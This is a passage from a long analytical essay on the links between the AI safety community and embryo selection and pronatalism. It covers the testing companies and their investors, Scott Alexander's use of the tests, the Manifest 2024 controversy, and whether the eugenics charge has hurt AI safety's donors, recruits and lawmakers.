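| Well-known AI safety donors who are also leading public advocates of more births | 0 of 3 | 1 of 4 |

Counting Musk barely changes the share of the field, but it raises the other two measures from zero to a third and a quarter. A critic who writes about famous people will therefore see a strong link. Without Musk, that link nearly disappears, although Tallinn's grant to the Collinses would remain.

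Including Musk still wouldn't show that concern about AI led him to pronatalism, or the reverse. He usually argues for more children on the grounds that shrinking populations will ruin civilisation, and that argument doesn't depend on worries about AI.

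## The embryo-selection companies and their backers

Another way to measure the overlap is to count how many of the people who build and fund embryo selection come from AI safety. Embryo-testing companies usually advertise their founders and best-known investors to attract customers and capital, so these names are often public. Much of the press coverage goes to Orchid, Nucleus and Herasight, which sell polygenic tests, and Preventive, which studies how to edit embryos. Together, the four companies have at least 29 publicly known founders, early leaders and individual investors. None appears to work in AI safety, though four have funded or advised a safety organisation.

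### The four companies

Noor Siddiqui, who runs Orchid, is a former fellow of Peter Thiel's foundation, according to Scientific American. She has often cited her mother's inherited blindness as her reason for doing this work. Orchid reads an embryo's whole genome for $2,500 and predicts only health risks. When it announced its first $4.6 million in funding, it named nine individual investors. They included Anne Wojcicki of the DNA-testing company 23andMe, Brian Armstrong and Fred Ehrsam of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and Jed McCaleb, the founder of the payment network Stellar. A later list from Orchid adds Vitalik Buterin and the geneticist George Church. Femtech Insider, which put the company's total funding at $12 million, also lists Fidji Simo, who has since become a senior executive at OpenAI.

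Three of these investors connect Orchid to AI safety. Buterin and McCaleb have given to MIRI, and McCaleb helped Tallinn fund some of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's early rounds. Church has advised the Future of Life Institute, and his laboratory received a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund for research on human eggs. All three have wide interests. Orchid's stated aim is to spare children the diseases that affected their parents.

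Kian Sadeghi founded Nucleus, which offers the longest list of traits. It screens for about 2,000 hereditary diseases, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026), and also predicts height, intelligence, eye colour and left-handedness. Parents can send in the DNA data of up to 20 embryos for about $6,000, or buy a package with IVF for about $40,000. Athletech News reported total funding of nearly $32 million, from investors including Thiel's venture firm, Founders Fund, and the Reddit founder Alexis Ohanian. Sourcery's *Nucleus Launches First Genetically Optimized Embryo* also lists several smaller funds and two more individuals, including Balaji Srinivasan, who had already backed Orchid.

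Sadeghi does refer to AI progress in his sales pitch. *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ* (Komando, 2026) quotes him as saying of his newest model, "AI is rapidly getting smarter. Now, humanity can, too." The remark resembles the Survival and Flourishing Fund's hope that enhancement will let people keep pace with machines. But it is an advertising line, and Sadeghi told NPR that parents want a better version of themselves, not "some kind of superbaby".

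Two researchers, Tobias Wolfram and Alexander Strudwick Young, introduced Herasight publicly in 2025, according to Futurism. The philosopher Jonathan Anomaly joined them early on. Herasight began with scores for 17 diseases, and its *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening* explains how it tested them. The company now also predicts height, longevity and IQ. It doesn't seem to have published a list of investors, so it could have an undisclosed backer from AI safety.

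Preventive does not sell anything yet. Its founder, Lucas Harrington, trained in the Berkeley laboratory of the gene-editing pioneer Jennifer Doudna and started an earlier company with her, according to KTVU's *Bay Area scientist launches new company with sights on gene-edited babies*. He has raised about $30 million to study whether doctors could safely edit embryos to prevent disease, a practice that 70 countries forbid or restrict. MIT Technology Review's report on the launch, reposted by Cybertechmag (2025), names Matt Krisiloff as a member of the founding team. Krisiloff also runs Conception, which, like Ovelle Bio, is trying to grow human eggs from stem cells.

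Harrington would not name his investors, apart from a firm he and Krisiloff run. Wall Street Journal reporter Katherine Long later told KQED that they included Armstrong and Sam Altman's family office. Fortune (2025) names Altman's husband, Oliver Mulherin, instead of Altman. Long also reported that Preventive's executives had privately discussed a couple with a genetic disease who were interested in taking part. Harrington called this inaccurate and said the company would not bring a baby to term before it had done enough preclinical research.

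### What the tests can do for IQ

By May 2026 the testing companies said they had scored thousands of embryos for hundreds of prospective parents, according to NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026). Their most disputed claims were about intelligence. A Herasight scientist promised gains of up to 9 IQ points, according to *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* (Fechtel, 2026). In September Nucleus announced a gap of 14.3 points between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos, but parents who choose the best embryo gain only half of that over an average one, about 7.2 points, as Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* explains. Shulman and Bostrom's formula gives roughly the same gain if the score explains 19% of the variation between siblings, as Nucleus claims, and siblings' IQs have a standard deviation of 10.6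 points: 1.54 × 10.6 × √0.19 = 7.1. An outside analysis cited by Komando put the gain nearer 5 points. The advertising industry's watchdog found that Nucleus had overstated its accuracy, and the company is appealing, according to The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026). Susan Klugman, a medical geneticist and former president of the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, told NPR that current evidence does not support the accuracy, safety or clinical value of such scores, least of all for complicated traits like IQ. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine has concluded that clinics should not offer them yet. Nobody can check the IQ predictions directly for years, because the first child selected this way was born only in 2020.

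### Thiel, Armstrong and Altman on AI risk

Peter Thiel once had the closest connection to AI safety of the three investors journalists name most often. He was an early backer of MIRI and DeepMind, but he now treats the field as an opponent. In 2025 lectures about the Antichrist, he gave Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as examples of the kind of person who might fill that role by trying to stop science. His stake in Nucleus comes through a venture firm with other partners, so it is weak evidence of his own view of embryo testing.

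Brian Armstrong has done more than Thiel or Altman to promote embryo editing. He invested in both Orchid and Preventive, argued publicly that the time was right for an embryo-editing company, and held private dinners about the technology, one of which Harrington attended. His position on AI is almost the opposite of the safety movement's. In 2023 he wrote that governments should not regulate AI and that the country should develop it as fast as possible, partly for national security.

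It is harder to say whether Altman belongs to the AI safety community. In 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In 2023 he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction and asked Congress to license the most powerful models. But in 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before each release would be disastrous. *Optimized Offspring* (D'Agostino 2026) reports that he was also an early investor in Genomic Prediction, the first company to sell polygenic embryo tests. In a 2017 blog post he predicted that both superhuman AI and genetic enhancement would happen. But he has invested in hundreds of companies, so two investments in reproduction are weak evidence of a larger plan.

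### Whether an AI company's chief belongs to AI safety

Altman has good reason to fear harm from AI, and OpenAI employs safety researchers to reduce it, but his own job is mainly to build and sell the systems that might cause it. When a campaign group asks for a pause in AI development, it is asking him to give up much of his company's business.

An investor in an AI company has an even weaker claim to belong to the AI safety community. Investors profit if the company grows, whether or not they have thought about extinction, while donors to METR or MIRI get no financial return.

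Critics can reply that the AI companies grew out of the AI safety community, so excluding their leaders now is too convenient. Good evidence supports this history. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. OpenAI took money from Open Philanthropy, and Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Many safety researchers still move between nonprofits and these companies.

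This history is reason to hold the field partly responsible for the companies. But it is a poor test of who belongs to the field today, because it would also include Thiel, who now opposes the field. Readers who still think Altman's warnings and his company's origins make him a member can add him to the count, along with Simo.

### How many have a tie

In the table, anyone who has funded or advised an AI safety organisation counts as having a tie. Thiel and Ohanian are listed as individuals, although they invested through their firms.

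| Company | Founders and early leaders | Named individual investors | People with a tie to AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchid | 1 | 17 | Buterin, McCaleb, Church |
| Nucleus | 1 | 4 | Thiel |
| Herasight | 3 | None known | None known |
| Preventive | 2 | 3 | None known, unless Altman counts |
| All four, without duplicates | 7 | 22 | 4 of 29 |

About 14% of the people behind these companies have some tie to AI safety. The share falls to 10% without Thiel and rises to 21% with Altman and Simo. All of the known ties belong to investors rather than to the seven founders and early leaders, who decide what the companies do.

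These percentages are rough because Orchid's later list ends with "and others", companies prefer to advertise famous investors, and some of the 29 may have donated to safety organisations privately.

The share of founders motivated by AI also depends on which companies are counted. Including Bootstrap Bio and GeneSmith's start-up, which both had founders who cited AI risk as a reason for their work, would raise that share, though not necessarily the share who work in AI safety. The best-funded companies have mostly grown out of genetics and ordinary venture capital, while those that set out to produce smarter people because of AI have struggled to raise money.

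Buterin, McCaleb and Church invested in Orchid, but the amounts each person invested aren't public. Orchid, Nucleus and Preventive have reportedly raised about $74 million in total, including $12 million for Orchid. If the three had supplied all of Orchid's money, they would account for 16% of that total. Their actual share must be far lower, because at least six funds and more than a dozen other people also invested in Orchid.

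Even a low share could be higher than the share among technology investors in general, few of whom have given to an AI safety group. But other connections are at least as common among the 22 investors. Armstrong, Ehrsam, Buterin and McCaleb made fortunes in cryptocurrency, and the MIT Technology Review report describes growing interest in edited babies among people in that business. Siddiqui and Buterin both held Thiel fellowships, as did Cathy Tie, who leads another embryo-editing start-up. A small circle of wealthy founders who invest in one another's projects would produce some overlap with AI safety even if none of them saw a connection between embryos and AI.

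### Scott Alexander as a customer

Scott Alexander, one of the companies' best-known customers, is closer to AI safety than any of their founders. He co-wrote *AI 2027* with four others and did much of the writing. A nonprofit led by a former OpenAI researcher published the forecast in April 2025. In its scenario, AI systems take over AI research and reach superintelligence within about three years, and in one of the two endings they kill nearly everyone by 2030. Alexander's part in the project is a good reason to count him as a member of the AI safety community, although he is mainly a blogger.

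A few months later he published *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* on Astral Codex Ten, a long and mostly favourable review of the testing companies. He disclosed in a footnote that he had used Orchid and Herasight to test his own embryos for a possible third child, and that he might invest in the field. Employees of Genomic Prediction and Herasight had also helped with his posts on genetics. The essay began when Herasight asked him to write about its results. He warned that the essay probably reflected Herasight's perspective better than its competitors', which he called "a major flaw".

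This warning matters because Alexander relied on Herasight for much of his case against Nucleus. A Herasight representative also proposed an adjustment to his table comparing the companies' results. Alexander checked it, decided it didn't especially favour Herasight, and printed the original table as well.

Alexander dismisses the statements of several professional societies as vague and tries to come up with better objections himself. The most important scientific objection is that a score may predict differences between families without predicting differences between siblings. For example, it may pick up genes that are common in well-off families, whose children do well for other reasons. Embryos from one couple share a family, so that part of the score doesn't help the couple choose between them. Alexander accepts the problem and wants companies to test their scores on siblings. He was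 reassured that Young, an authority on this problem, turned out to be working with Herasight, but that also means Young's endorsement is not independent.

Another objection is that genes which help in one way can harm in another. For instance, genes associated with more education also slightly raise the risk of anorexia. Alexander replies that parents of a naturally brilliant child don't regret the extra risk, and that selecting against one disease usually lowers the risk of others or leaves it unchanged.

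His response to concerns about inequality is weaker. The tests work best for people of European ancestry, because most genetic data comes from them. By Herasight's figures, a European couple choosing among five embryos could cut their child's risk of diabetes by 47%, but an African couple could cut it by only 29%. He expects testing to get cheaper, as genome sequencing has, but admits that IVF has barely become cheaper in 25 years and remains unpleasant for women. He also considers how children might feel if their parents had chosen them for their eyes and ignored their cancer risk.

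His financial case assumes, as he says, that parents hardly discount future money. He estimates that an IQ point adds $670 a year to earnings, so six points over a 40-year career would be worth $160,800, three times Herasight's price of $53,250. If parents discount those earnings by 3% a year and the child works from 22 to 62, the gain is worth a little under $50,000 at birth, less than the test costs.

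Alexander has used embryo selection privately and argued for it publicly, which are two of the five degrees of involvement. He comes close to a third. He mentions in the essay that one recipient of his ACX Grants was working on a better free predictor for embryo screening, but he doesn't say whether the grant paid for that work.

None of this shows that he supports embryo selection because of AI. His biggest doubt about embryo selection is that AI might make it pointless, since the diseases it prevents mostly strike decades from now. He reports the transhumanist argument that if AGI arrives late, smarter people might handle it better, and says he likes it. But he explains his own decision by a mixture of cost-benefit analysis and "romantic/aesthetic commitments", the same mixture that makes him want children despite the uncertain future.

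## The Manifest conference and the cost to AI safety's reputation

Scott Alexander was also a guest at Manifest, a June 2024 festival about forecasting and prediction markets, where people bet on future events. The organisers advertised 57 speakers, including Yudkowsky and Soares of MIRI, Simone and Malcolm Collins, GeneSmith, Stephen Hsu of Genomic Prediction and Jonathan Anomaly, now of Herasight. They rented Lighthaven, Lightcone's venue in Berkeley, and about 600 people came. A week later the Guardian reported that several speakers had expressed racist or eugenic views. The dispute that followed is the best-documented case for judging whether such associations have harmed AI safety.

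### The Guardian's report

The article, by Jason Wilson and Ali Winston, covered the people who spoke at Lighthaven and a lawsuit in which the bankrupt exchange FTX was trying to recover about $5 million from Lightcone and a related charity. Austin Chen, who had invited about two-thirds of Manifest's special guests, responded in *Why so many “racists” at Manifest?* (2024). The table compares what the Guardian reported about five guests with Chen's account of their invitations.

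| Guest | What the Guardian reported | Why the organisers invited him |
|---|---|---|
| Richard Hanania, political writer | Called for more policing, imprisonment and surveillance of Black people | He defends prediction markets and had run a forecasting contest with the organisers |
| Jonathan Anomaly, philosopher | Published a 2018 paper called "Defending Eugenics", which favoured a non-coercive kind | Chen had admired his talk on embryo screening |
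| Stephen Hsu, physicist | Resigned from a senior university post in 2020 after protesters accused him of promoting scientific racism | Chen's co-founder invited him |
| Razib Khan, genetics writer | Lost a New York Times contract after a report on his writing for far-right outlets | Chen's co-founder invited him |
| Brian Chau, lobbyist | Had a long record of racist and sexist comments online | To debate a campaigner for pausing AI |

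Only Anomaly and Hsu work in embryo selection, and most of the complaints were about race. Chau's organisation promotes "effective accelerationism", the view that technology should advance without restraint. That makes him an opponent of AI safety, so it is a mistake to count him as evidence against it.

*Against the Guardian's hit piece on Manifest* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2024) alleged several factual errors in the Guardian's article, one of which the newspaper corrected. It also accused the journalists of collecting the worst remarks of a few members to discredit a whole group. Quillette (2024) published a similar defence of the festival by Theo Jaffee, who recalled a lecture on mathematics and a market for rare objects.

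The most serious factual dispute was about money. FTX's lawyers alleged that its funds had paid the deposit on Lighthaven, but Oliver Habryka, the head of Lightcone, denied this. In *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, a fundraising appeal from late 2024, Habryka wrote that Lightcone had returned about half of what it received from FTX's charitable fund. The errors about money don't affect the report about the speakers, and Chen agreed that some of the speakers were controversial.

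### The organisers' answer

Chen wrote that he had looked for notable speakers attendees would enjoy hearing, and that he cared more about what a speaker could contribute than about a spotless past. He found some of Hanania's tweets distasteful but valued his longer writing. He also argued that a prediction market needs people who disagree strongly enough to bet against one another.

A couple of months before the conference, the organisers worried that provocative guests would drive reasonable people away and so make up a larger share of those who remained. They therefore added guests known for being warm and kind. Chen thought afterwards that they could have done more of this.

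In the same post, Chen said he supports pronatalism because the world would be better with more children. He helps run Manifund, so his remark is slight evidence that some people who direct funding in the field sympathise with pronatalism. He did not say that his view influences any grants.

Chen guessed that 15–25% of attendees were effective altruists and said that no effective altruist funder had sponsored the festival. Its connection with AI safety was closer than this suggests. Manifund co-organised Manifest and is the fiscal sponsor of PauseAI US, a campaign group. At least seven of the 57 speakers work on AI safety: Yudkowsky, Soares, Katja Grace, Joe Carlsmith, Ajeya Cotra, Holly Elmore and Rob Miles. Chen had to defend inviting seven people, the five men in the table and the Collinses. Nobody was in both groups, although Yudkowsky and Soares favour genetic enhancement.

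### How the forums divided

*My experience at the controversial Manifest 2024* (2024) is the most detailed criticism from inside. An attendee wrote it under a pseudonym for fear of harming future dealings with Rationalists. The attendee classed eight special guests at Manifest and a related event under eugenics or "human biodiversity", a term that people who believe in inborn racial differences use for their views. These eight made up at most 14% of Manifest's list of 57 special guests. The attendee thought these guests had drawn a larger crowd with the same interests, some of whom tested strangers with coded remarks about "demographics". Curtis Yarvin, a writer who opposes democracy, hosted an unofficial party at his house for people from the festival.

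The same attendee found people extremely friendly, had a good time and would probably go again. The attendee welcomed the aim of healthier and smarter babies and saw embryo selection as separate from racism, but objected to a choice of speakers that attracted people for the controversy.

A Black attendee commented on Chen's post that they had almost stayed away because of Hanania, and had then overheard someone ask him why minorities do badly in so many fields. The attendee found many of the "edgy" guests kind and the experience good overall, but thought that plenty of reasonable people would not have felt comfortable there. Peter, a professional forecaster who runs an AI think tank, said he doesn't attend because of such guests. Others defended Hanania as someone who persuades right-wing readers to care about animal suffering and open borders.

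People who work on AI safety were on both sides. Peter stayed away, while several well-known researchers spoke there. Habryka said he was glad to have hosted the festival but did not endorse everyone who rented the venue. He expected to rent it one day to teams that make AI more capable, whose work he condemns more than almost anything.

In one of the better exchanges under the attendee's post, two commenters debated what makes a belief unacceptable at a conference. The first objected to beliefs that exclude people, arguing that a claim about the intelligence of Black people threatens the standing of Black participants in a way that a claim about nuclear power does not threaten anyone's. The second replied that every belief offends somebody, and that letting the offended choose the speakers gives them a heckler's veto. The first had the stronger argument, since a physicist can lose an argument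 about nuclear power without losing their place at the conference. But the distinction is hard to apply to embryo selection, which some disabled people regard as a judgement on their lives and many parents regard as medicine.

### Bostrom's email

A shorter dispute had begun in January 2023, when Nick Bostrom published an apology for a 1996 email. Writing as a student to an online group of extropians, he had claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. He called the email disgusting, repudiated it, and said he did not support eugenics as people commonly understand the word. But he left it to others to say whether genes contribute to differences between groups, and critics thought this evasive.

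The Centre for Effective Altruism condemned Bostrom's words as "reprehensible". Some community members thought the condemnation was too harsh, and others were still complaining in 2024 that the community had never distanced itself from him. Oxford University investigated and, according to him, concluded that he was not a racist and that his apology was sincere.

In April 2024 Oxford closed his Future of Humanity Institute, one of the places where AI safety began. The closure was a loss to the field. The email may have made the final decision easier, but the philosophy faculty had already stopped the institute from hiring and raising funds in 2020, more than two years before the email became public.

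### Public opinion

Few members of the public know enough about these communities to have an opinion of them. In 2022 Rethink Priorities estimated that roughly 1% to 3% of American adults knew what effective altruism was. If the share were 3%, a third of those people had heard the eugenics charge, and all of that third turned against AI safety because of it, support for the field would fall by one percentage point, less than the margin of error of an ordinary poll.

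No published poll seems to ask what people think of AI safety researchers and whether they connect them with eugenics, so any loss of public trust on this account is conjecture. Polls do show that concern about AI itself has held up. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and was still 50% in 2025. YouGov found that 46% were at least somewhat concerned in April 2023 that AI could end the human race, and 43% in June 2025. People can fear AI and still distrust those who warn about it, but these results make it unlikely that the charge of eugenics has discredited the warning itself.

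### Relations with AI ethics researchers

The charge has most clearly damaged AI safety's reputation among researchers who study bias, labour conditions and other present harms of AI. *Views on AI aren't binary* reports that some of them think the TESCREAL ideologies undermine the moral and intellectual legitimacy of alignment research. People who believe this are unlikely to want to sign a joint letter or share a platform with alignment researchers. Each side then loses an ally, since both support many of the same regulations.

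The eugenics charge may explain only part of the split. *Views on AI aren't binary* groups the ethics side's complaints under five headings: weak evidence for the risks, a homogeneous membership, failures of integrity, an unequal share of money and attention, and bad treatment of ethics researchers. The eugenics charge is one item under integrity, alongside elitism and conflicts of interest. The paper also reports that the tension was already several years old in 2023, when the term TESCREAL became widely known, and suggests that one root of the dispute is disagreement about how likely AI is to escape human control.

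The reaction to the 2023 letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments fits this account. Gebru and three co-authors replied that the letter distracted from the harms companies were already causing, and they attacked longtermism as a dangerous ideology. They would still have had most of their objections if nobody in AI safety had ever mentioned genes. The charge seems to have made an existing quarrel more bitter and given some people, though nobody has counted how many, a moral reason to refuse to cooperate.

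### Recruitment and departures

Individual cases of people staying away are well documented. Peter works on AI policy and uses forecasting in his job, but he avoids a festival that he would otherwise enjoy. The pseudonymous attendee wanted effective altruism to separate itself from the Rationalists. Both remained active in their communities, so colleagues lost contact with each other, but neither person left the field.

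People who looked at the field once, disliked the people associated with it and went elsewhere would be a more serious loss, and they rarely write about it. The number of people in the field rose during the years of these scandals, but that doesn't rule out such a loss. The number might have risen faster without the scandals, or the people who stayed away might have been disproportionately Black or disabled, which a headcount wouldn't show.

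The best-known resignations of 2026 had other causes. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning of human extinction and saying that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to that month's Center for AI Safety newsletter, *AISN #81*.

### Donors

Dustin Moskovitz has said more clearly than any other donor that associations like those at Manifest affected his giving. *An update from Good Ventures* (Berger, 2024) announced that the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, would stop funding several areas that made up less than 5% of its annual grants. In the discussion that followed, Moskovitz wrote that he no longer wanted to discover that he had paid to give somebody he loathed a platform. He blamed Rationalists for making room for such people through "decoupling", the habit of judging an idea apart from its associations, and called a forum post from the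 previous week a stark example. He probably meant one of the posts about Manifest.

Good Ventures stopped supporting Lightcone. Habryka wrote in his appeal that the foundation would no longer accept recommendations to fund Lightcone, and that Open Philanthropy was avoiding anything that might damage Moskovitz's reputation. He believed that most of Open Philanthropy's safety staff still thought LessWrong was well worth funding.

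Manifest 2024 cannot have been the original cause, because Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023) already included a $370,000 "exit grant" for Lightcone's work outside LessWrong and some new projects. Habryka also dated Moskovitz's growing caution to before the conference in *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, a podcast that its hosts call one-sided.

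| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2022 | FTX, one of Lightcone's three main sources of money, collapses |
| 2023 | Open Philanthropy makes its exit grant |
| Mid-2023 to early 2024 | Moskovitz becomes more careful of his reputation, by Habryka's account |
| 7–9 June 2024 | Manifest takes place |
| 14 June 2024 | Open Philanthropy publicises the Good Ventures decision, having already told the affected grantees |
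| 16 June 2024 | The Guardian publishes its article |

Earlier controversies of the same kind could still have contributed. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of effective altruism, notes that protests led the organisers of the 2023 festival to turn Hanania's talk into a book signing. Pollock guessed in *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us* that the loss was fallout from FTX. Moskovitz himself gave several reasons, including limited time and energy and a fear of retaliation for his political work. Some of the areas he left, such as insect welfare, have no connection with race or eugenics.

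Open Philanthropy's 2023 grants to Lightcone totaled $2.96 million over two years, or about $1.5 million a year. If all of that disappeared because of disputed speakers, the loss would be under 1% of the hundreds of millions of dollars that grantmakers in the field give each year. The loss was serious for Lightcone, though its budget had already fallen from $8 million a year to $3 million during 2023, and FTX's collapse was a major cause.

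Customers seem to have been less worried than donors. Lighthaven's revenue in 2024 was about $1.8 million, compared with the $1 million Habryka had projected. Months after the Guardian's article, he raised his forecast for 2025 from $1.2 million to $2.6 million. Two other donors, Buterin and McCaleb, had each given Lightcone $1 million in 2023. Both have also invested in Orchid, so an association that repels one donor may not trouble another.

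Lightcone's tie to enhancement goes beyond renting out its venue. Habryka's appeal lists six people whom Lightcone was permanently supporting at Lighthaven, including Gene Smith, evidently the GeneSmith who wrote the "superbabies" post. The appeal doesn't describe the support.

### Lawmakers

In September 2024, three months after the Guardian's article, the field suffered its most painful legislative defeat when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the California safety bill that Musk had supported. Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. OpenAI, Meta and Andreessen's investment firm had opposed it, mainly because they thought it would harm innovation or the open release of models. A year later Newsom signed a narrower safety bill by the same state senator. No vote or veto is known to have depended on concerns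 about eugenics.

Industry opponents usually called AI safety advocates "doomers". In a 2023 essay, Andreessen described people who fear AI as a cult, and in 2025 the White House adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of spreading fear to capture its regulators. Accusing safety advocates of eugenics would be awkward for these opponents, because several of the best-known among them have reportedly backed embryo testing or editing themselves.

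Events since then suggest that the charge has not kept politicians or public figures away from AI safety campaigners. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people with widely differing politics signed it, including Hinton and Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. The list doesn't show who declined to sign or why.

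*AISN #81* reports that public attention to AI risk surged in September 2026, after Coxon's resignation. That month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill is stronger evidence than the statement because both sponsors are progressives, whose supporters would be among the most likely to reject a movement they thought eugenic. It has not become law. *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, attacked the bill in November 2026, objecting to its scope and claiming in the headline that it would criminalise today's AI.

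No prominent opponent of the statement or the bill appears to have relied on the eugenics charge. Torres, who has pressed the charge most forcefully, did so in October 2025 in the attack on Yudkowsky and Soares's book. But Torres wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, and so is closer on policy to Sanders and Casar than to the companies. Sanders and Casar may also have attracted attention partly because they are not from the AI safety community, in which case their bill is weak evidence of how lawmakers regard the community.

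### Separating one cause from the others

Someone who thought less of AI safety in late 2024 than in 2022 had several possible reasons. FTX collapsed two months before Bostrom's apology. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, some of whose members had ties to effective altruism, dismissed Altman and then had to take him back, and many in the industry blamed the movement. AI companies' lobbying also grew over the same period. A Guardian headline combined two of these reasons by saying that Bankman-Fried had funded a group with racist ties, so a reader who recoiled from the article could have been reacting to the fraud, the racism or both.

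An experiment could separate these reasons by giving everyone the same description of a safety organisation and its proposals. One group would read nothing more. A second would also read about links to advocates of eugenics, a third would read about FTX's donations, and a fourth would read a passage calling the staff doomers. Everyone would then say how much they trusted the organisation and whether they supported its proposals. If half of the first group trusted it, about 1,600 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall of five percentage points in trust. A fifth group that read only about embryo screening would be worth adding, to test whether people object to the genetics or to the racism.

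This would show how the charge can affect people who hear it, but not how many have heard it. To estimate its overall effect, researchers could compare organisations over time. Suppose applications to programmes held at Lighthaven fell by 10% after June 2024, while applications to similar programmes elsewhere rose by 5%. The 15-point difference would be a first estimate. The "doomer" label should have hurt both groups about equally. But FTX's collapse hurt Lightcone more than most, so the comparison would need other organisations that had also taken FTX's money.

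There are too few donors and legislators for statistical analysis. Organisations would have to ask those who turned them down to rank their reasons, preferably through an outsider, so that they could speak freely. Moskovitz's comments are valuable because donors rarely explain themselves in public.

### Whether to distance the field in public

Those who want AI safety and effective altruism to distance themselves from eugenics and race science argue that these subjects don't help the mission, since testing an AI model, for example, doesn't require a theory of racial differences. They also argue that newcomers with little time will judge a movement by quick signs, and that one of the quickest is whether it includes people who seem racist. They expect the movement to underestimate how many people it loses this way because it never hears from those who leave. A commenter under *Why so many racists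 at Manifest* added that most of the world interprets silence as consent, and that once people on a forum begin to defend the conference's guests, open criticism is the only way to limit the damage.

Others argue that condemnation can create the association it is meant to deny. Another commenter in that thread guessed that less than a tenth as many effective altruists would have known Hanania was at Manifest if the forum hadn't debated it. Accusers also make mistakes. Peter at first cited an essay by Hanania as saying that unusual pronouns are worse than genocide, and withdrew the example when others pointed out that the essay was about why people's anger doesn't match their priorities. He still wouldn't attend events with Hanania, but he apologised for seeming to blame people merely for associating with him.

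The deeper worry is that making researchers pass a test of their private opinions would harm open inquiry. Some would leave, and others would learn to hide what they think, which is a bad habit for people whose job is to report dangers. The fear that AI might escape human control once sounded absurd too, and people could discuss it because some communities tolerated strange ideas. Habryka told Moskovitz that this tolerance had helped attract donors such as Tallinn, Buterin and McCaleb.

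Much of this disagreement disappears once people specify what distancing would involve. Choosing different speakers is easy for an organiser, and there is good evidence, though from only a few cases, that the old choices kept useful people away. Policing what staff believe, or what they do in a fertility clinic, would be far harder, and nothing in the record suggests that it would bring back any donors, recruits or lawmakers. Moskovitz objected to paying for a platform, which an organisation controls, and Peter objected to who else was at an event.

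The Centre for Effective Altruism condemned Bostrom quickly and clearly, but its statement did not satisfy critics and annoyed some members. A public statement would probably do more good if it explicitly rejected racism and left embryo selection to prospective parents, since even the attendee who complained most about Manifest was happy to see parents have healthier and smarter babies. Manifest's organisers have kept their approach. According to Thorstad, Hsu and a pseudonymous blogger on race and intelligence spoke there in both 2025 and 2026, Hanania spoke in 2025, and Khan spoke in 2026.
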